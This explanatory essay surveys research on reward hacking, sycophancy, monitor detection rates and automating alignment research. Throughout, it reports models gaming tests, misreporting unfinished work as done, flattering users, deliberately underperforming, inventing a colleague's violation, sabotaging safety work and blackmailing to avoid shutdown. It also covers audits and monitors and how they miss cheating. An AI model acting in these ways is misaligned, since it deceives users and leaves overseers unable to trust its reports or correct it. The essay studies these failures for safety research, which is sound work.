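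IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model's scores on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests rose sharply when it learned to cheat. Its behaviors included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues, according to CyberScoop.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open Llama model. They trained it with RL for just 24 steps on 103 programming problems that had incorrect tests, and gave it hints about two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

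The researchers then tested these models on situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can invent a violation. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including this one, into a score from 0 to 1. The five runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour rose as these models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

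Both experiments gave the models hints, so they show what can follow from cheating but not how often a model would discover how to cheat on its own. Still, they weaken both arguments' assumption that a failure originates in the domain where it appears. Someone who saw only the trading assistant's failure might blame a vague goal, when the cause was a flawed programming test.

### Flattery and work that looks finished

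In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

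A computer can count thumbs-up ratings as easily as passed tests, so the reward was crisp. But it measured whether people liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them. This failure is very close to the one Christiano described in 2019, except that the public noticed it within days.

Milder flattery is harder to notice. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when someone described deceiving or manipulating another person. In their experiments, people rated flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A developer that trained on those ratings would make its model more flattering while its satisfaction figures improved.

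*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes a related problem in long tasks. Its author mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. The problems were worst on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check. The author believed models were learning to make their work look good faster than they were learning to make it good.

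For example, the author asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. When the author asked a model directly if it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered immediately that it hadn't. The author suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious.

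The essay relies mainly on one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks and models that are no longer the newest, and it gives no failure rates. The author also says it is often unclear whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work. The lack of numbers is not a good reason to dismiss the account, because good numbers are hardest to get for work that is hard to check.

### Do failures occur earlier or do people notice them earlier?

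Both arguments might seem right if failures happen everywhere but people detect them first where checking is easy. The number of failures people see is roughly the number that occur multiplied by the share they catch.

*ImpossibleBench* shows how much the share of cheating that gets caught can vary, even within programming. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on simple puzzles but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. If models cheated in 20% of runs on both, the monitors would flag about 17–18% of the puzzle runs and 8–13% of the software runs, and someone could easily conclude that models cheated less often on the software tasks.

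Monitors can also report cheating that didn't happen. *EvilGenie* cites METR figures in which an AI judge missed 16.7% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, a judge checking 789 runs, 18 of which involved cheating, would flag 15 correctly and about 35 wrongly. The apparent cheating rate would be 6.3%, almost three times the true rate. Better monitors therefore need to raise fewer false alarms as well as catch more cheating.

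Several kinds of evidence could separate occurrence from detection:

| Evidence | If failures really occur earlier on checkable tasks | If people only detect them earlier there |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes planted in both kinds of task | Models exploit more of them on checkable tasks | Models exploit similar shares |
| Known failures planted for auditors to find | Auditors find similar shares in both | Auditors miss more on hard-to-check tasks |
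| Old outputs graded again with better methods | Few hidden failures turn up in hard-to-check work | Many turn up |

Planted loopholes are the most direct test, because researchers know in advance what counts as cheating and don't have to rely on noticing it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings, three with coding and five without. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a customer-service setting, it can protect its rating by sending the feedback link to friendly customers but not to angry ones.

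All the leading models the researchers tested exploited a loophole at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after RL, mostly on mathematics and programming. On average, RL raised the exploitation rate by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Because the researchers counted exploitation directly in every setting, easier detection can't explain this difference.

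The size of the difference may mislead, however. A rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase, while a rise from 40% to 57% is only a 43% increase, even though it adds more percentage points. Before RL, some models also couldn't get far enough in one coding setting to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. Among the leading models, average rates were highest in an easy coding setting, a multiple-choice setting and the sales setting, which doesn't suggest a clean division between goals that are easy to specify and goals that are hard to specify.

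The other settings also had simple incentives such as a quota or a rating. These settings therefore test whether models cheat outside programming, but not whether models fail at goals that nobody can score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. This makes it risky to estimate hidden failures in advice or management from visible ones in code.

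Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or giving unhelpful answers, and ran a blind test of whether its audits would reveal them. Suppose a similar test showed that auditors caught nine of ten saboteurs in code and three of ten in advice. Nine real reports from code and three from advice would then suggest equal numbers of saboteurs in each. The models in Anthropic's test weren't trained to hide, so one that tried to hide would probably be harder to catch.

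Researchers can also ask people to judge answers that are hard for them to check but that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions about long passages and with programming problems, giving graders only a few minutes for each. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Someone looking only at approval ratings would have concluded that the models had improved on both tasks.

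Failures can go unnoticed at first even in programming. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a signal of a model's tendency to exploit its score. The signal appeared about 40 training steps before visible cheating and about 45 before the model began to misbehave on unrelated questions. The later behaviour could partly reflect a general trend during training, but the delay suggests that a problem can start before the first visible failure.

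The dates of the best-known failures suggest a simpler explanation than either argument, which is that failures appear first wherever developers first train heavily. Researchers had documented sycophancy in chatbots by 2023, when developers were already training them on human approval. Widely publicised cheating by reasoning models began in late 2024, when developers were training them heavily on checkable tasks. A failure tied to a hard-to-state goal therefore came first among language models, but cheating in simulators came first in the longer history of AI because RL began there.

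Failures seem to appear first wherever developers first apply strong training to a flawed score. This could be tested by checking a prediction from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues that exploitation outside programming will rise more once companies extend RL to a wider range of work. If it rises in planted tests soon after companies make that change, the order of training is probably the main cause. If better audits of older models reveal just as much exploitation, people had been missing it.

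### Checkable tasks can have wide proxy gaps

Checkable tasks differ greatly in how well the score matches the goal. Verma compares several tasks that a program can score:

| Task | What the program checks | Proxy gap | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Final answer | Low | The model runs out of space before it answers |
| Locating an object in a picture | Overlap with the correct box | Low | The training and test data don't match |
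| Writing code | Tests | Low to medium | Weak tests |
| Answering questions by searching | Words shared with the correct answer | Medium | Credit for the wrong passage |
| Searching efficiently | Cost, repetition and use of sources | High | Good search habits without correct answers |
| Filling in a web form | Final state, plus credit for steps | High | Collecting credit for steps without finishing |

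A score can be exact and still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent using a web form earns 1 point for a booking and 0.1 for each completed field, to help it get started before it is trained. An agent that fills and clears one field 20 times earns 2 points without booking anything. Partial credit made learning possible in the Manufactoria puzzles, but here it also rewards the agent for refilling a field without making a booking.

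Verma's ratings are a practitioner's judgments, and the one for code looks generous. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many of the fixes that passed tests, and GPT-5 often passed altered tests by ignoring its instructions. Still, the comparison helps correct the idea that scoring a task with a program makes it safe.

### What fixes have achieved

The most impressive results come from programming, where researchers can count the cheating:

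| Change | Model or measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| The same instruction | o3 | over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Let the model give up and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it made the models worse at ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved more of their ability and stopped the most obvious form of cheating. The option to give up helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped OpenAI's models, so a fix that works for one company's models may not work for another's.

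Fixing flawed tests may work better than asking a model not to exploit them. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a method that repairs such tests during training. Over 160 steps, the cheating rate averaged about 37% without repairs, and 0.30% and 0.06% with two versions of the method. The repairs also made the model more capable, presumably because training stopped rewarding the wrong solutions. Its honest success rate on problems kept out of training roughly doubled, from 9.5% to between 19% and 20%.

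A different approach, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated, but their scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Another group tried to reproduce the effect and found no measurable benefit, so it may depend on the model or the set-up.

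Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same idea before RL, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably about reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate, so asking about its views would have suggested that the fix had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than those of models that had never seen the documents.

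Hard-to-check work has no equally convincing fix. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, but a model that is only slightly too agreeable may please most of its raters. Instructions against cheating work best when someone can name the trick in advance. Redwood Research's author found that AI reviewers helped on straightforward cases but often missed cheating unless told to look for it. Even then, a misleading write-up sometimes fooled them.

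Rewarding models for passing these reviews could make the problem worse, because even a crisp test for honesty measures a proxy, and a model can pass it without being honest. Christiano warned that if people give more influence to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes a good strategy for any system that seeks influence.

The Redwood essay gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. It expects similar problems to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the task. If so, visible failures will become rarer while the hardest ones to see remain. In a related argument, Christiano worried in 2019 that people who are good at stopping small failures may have no medium-sized ones as a warning before a large one.

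## Will alignment research lag behind capability research?

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of preventing failures like these. *Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems do what people want and how to tell whether they will, while *capability research* makes them able to do more. If AI speeds up capability research first, companies may build systems that nobody yet knows how to trust. Capability research may speed up first because it more often has a crisp score and experiments that are easy to repeat.

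### Some alignment tests are unsafe to run

A capability researcher can change how a model is trained, run a benchmark, and keep the change if the score rises. Even when a question can't be scored directly, such as whether an idea is promising, the answer eventually shows up in a benchmark result. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do serious harm if it could, but can't safely test this by giving it a real opportunity.

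*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer who wants an economically productive AI could train it to raise the value of a pretend trading account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each successive measure is closer to what the developer wants but risks more money. A reckless developer could still survive several failures and learn from them. The equivalent test for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is to release it. If it were misaligned, people might not be able to correct it.

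Researchers therefore use safer substitutes, such as simulated temptations, which provide only limited evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 audits, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. At a million uses a day, that still allows for almost 3,000 incidents daily. If the model can tell an audit from real use, we can't be confident of even that limit.

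How serious the problem is depends on how much we can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a fix that worked on one has a good chance of working on the next, and early failures may be small enough for us to survive. The note treats this as one of the main unsettled questions.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), sorts research by how people judge it.

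| Kind of research | How people judge it | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a metric improved | Make a model flatter users less often |
| Ordinary empirical science | Run experiments, interpret them, and test what the interpretation predicts | Trace which parts of a network produce an answer |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Work out how a future AI might escape oversight, before any AI is able to |

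Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging work in biology and physics, which also needs interpretation. People have a much weaker record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, since they can argue for centuries without seeing the answer. But conceptual questions can become empirical. Researchers discussed AI deception in theory for years before models were capable enough to test.

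*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) revises this picture by grouping the choice of metrics with conceptual research. An AI agent may be able to raise almost any alignment score it is given, but someone still has to decide which scores are worth raising. Cotton-Barratt thinks this decision is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

### How an honest effort could go wrong

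*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people study the next. The research feeds into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI doing the research isn't scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong.

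Their argument depends on tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. People reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show one. They are much less reliable at judging how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a far more capable one.

Training an AI on reviewers' approval can concentrate its errors among the kinds reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. A person's report with eight obvious errors and two subtle ones would have an average of 2.6 errors left after review. An AI trained to satisfy those reviewers might make one obvious error and four subtle ones, half as many in total, but its report would have an average of 3.7 left after review.

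The AI may also make some mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also expect AI to produce far more research than people do, leaving reviewers less time for each piece.

Combining results from several papers is a separate problem, because the papers may share assumptions. Suppose people start at even odds that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Treating them as independent would then understate the risk more than 300-fold, even if each paper reported its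 own uncertainty accurately. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and the blind spots it produces.

Science usually corrects such mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, and gave up the idea after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The delay was harmless, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

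Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both with limitations. Developers could train AI on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, but this teaches the AI about honesty only if the tests measure it well. They could also break a hard judgment into easier ones, perhaps with help from AI judges. But some of the pieces will still be hard to judge, and people will have to recombine them without double-counting shared evidence.

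It is hard to dispute that correlated evidence supports a conclusion less strongly than the same amount of independent evidence. The claim that reviewers will miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans is plausible but untested, though current models do sometimes misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one AI hides errors in a collection of papers and people with AI assistants try to find them.

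### Will philosophy trail technology?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, raised a similar worry in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Some decisions about powerful AI depend on philosophical questions, such as what people should value, and AI may speed up technology much more than philosophy. Dai wants AI to be able to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but that requires progress in understanding how philosophy works, which is another philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, Dai doubts that AI will help much.

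The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that technology has always moved faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI will widen the gap. Shah guessed that AI might narrow it, because people are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room to improve, but called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

The evidence since then is mixed. Carlsmith found in 2025 that leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and pointed out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. But in METR's tests in November 2026, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI had already beaten expert debaters at changing people's minds, so its persuasiveness may be improving faster than its ability to judge arguments. Dai feared this, but the persuasion and scoring results come from very different tests.

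### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

Much of Leike's evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI puts a model in a tempting situation and another judges what it does. Several companies' models did better on these audits during 2025. Anthropic had found earlier models willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After it added some training examples aimed at such behaviour, the blackmail rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

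Leike also thinks researchers set themselves too hard a target when they try to align a superintelligence directly. They only need an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it. They can read its work because it is in their own field. If human researchers could eventually solve the whole problem, so could that AI.

Leike says research taste takes up very little of alignment researchers' time. An AI could also make up for poor taste by running many experiments, as in capability research. That works for questions with a score, but nobody can try 300 safety assessments and see which turn out to be right. Taste could also account for much of the difficulty despite taking little time, because a decision made in an hour can determine whether a year's work was useful.

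Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. The two largely agree about today's models and differ mainly on what success with them predicts.

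Capability research may also meet these obstacles. Carlsmith notes that companies want AI to devise business strategies and cancer treatments, which are hard to evaluate, so they will pay for better ways to judge such work. Some of those methods should carry over to alignment. But a company can eventually see whether a strategy made money or a treatment helped patients, and use the results to improve its AI judges. Commercial pressure therefore probably helps least with alignment questions that can't be tested safely.

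Capability research also needs judgment. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people are still pivotal when AI agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. If capability research stalls for lack of good ideas or benchmarks, alignment research will have more time to catch up. However, researchers can still show that a mediocre capability idea works if it raises a score.

### Nine AI researchers and a weak teacher

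In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers try to train a stronger model well using only those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

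If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means the student reached 70%.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they could invent new methods and submit as many answers as they liked, but the difference is still very large.

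The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see which solutions worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

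### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, which is low if a method does badly on any one of them. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

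The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The leading method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to write down an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points in their scores, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

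A further experiment comes closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

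Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research, so it may be unsafe to assume that AI models doing research always do their best.

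These experiments are good evidence that AI can now do alignment research when the results can be scored. They give little evidence about conceptual work because people chose the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues first titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement of the study that researchers can quantify common failures, but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

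Even measurable alignment work could slow down, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Running 96 half-hour training runs one after another takes 48 hours, but 96 three-day tests would take more than nine months. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Which research should AI take over first?

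Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first and use it to help automate conceptual research. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on how well people judge difficult arguments with AI help, or on when a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. People could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. Leike's approach also starts with the measurable parts, which would free people to work on the rest.

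Cotton-Barratt agrees that empirical work will come first but concludes that people who want to help should work on conceptual research and better metrics, which would otherwise arrive late. Empirical work needs almost the same skills as capability research, so companies will automate it anyway. frmsaul proposes a large public benchmark of safety research so that companies compete on it, but accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics matter.

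Bowkis and colleagues think companies shouldn't hand over the final judgments to AI until it has shown that it can make them reliably. One way to test this is to give a model the notes from a finished research project that it can't have seen in training, ask it to continue the work, and compare its decisions with what the researchers later learned. Dai's argument implies that people should also work on philosophy before AI reaches human level, since they may not be able to leave it to AI afterwards.

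These proposals are compatible for now, because people still choose the metrics and write the safety assessments. They conflict once AI can do an assessment that people can't fully check and a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Leike's approach would then depend on how much of the AI's research people can still read and understand, while Bowkis and colleagues would want evidence that the AI's judgment is reliable. If that evidence isn't ready, the company can keep alignment research from falling behind only by slowing its capability work. Carlsmith considers such restraint important even if the optimistic plan succeeds, because an AI that is good at alignment research will still need time to do it.
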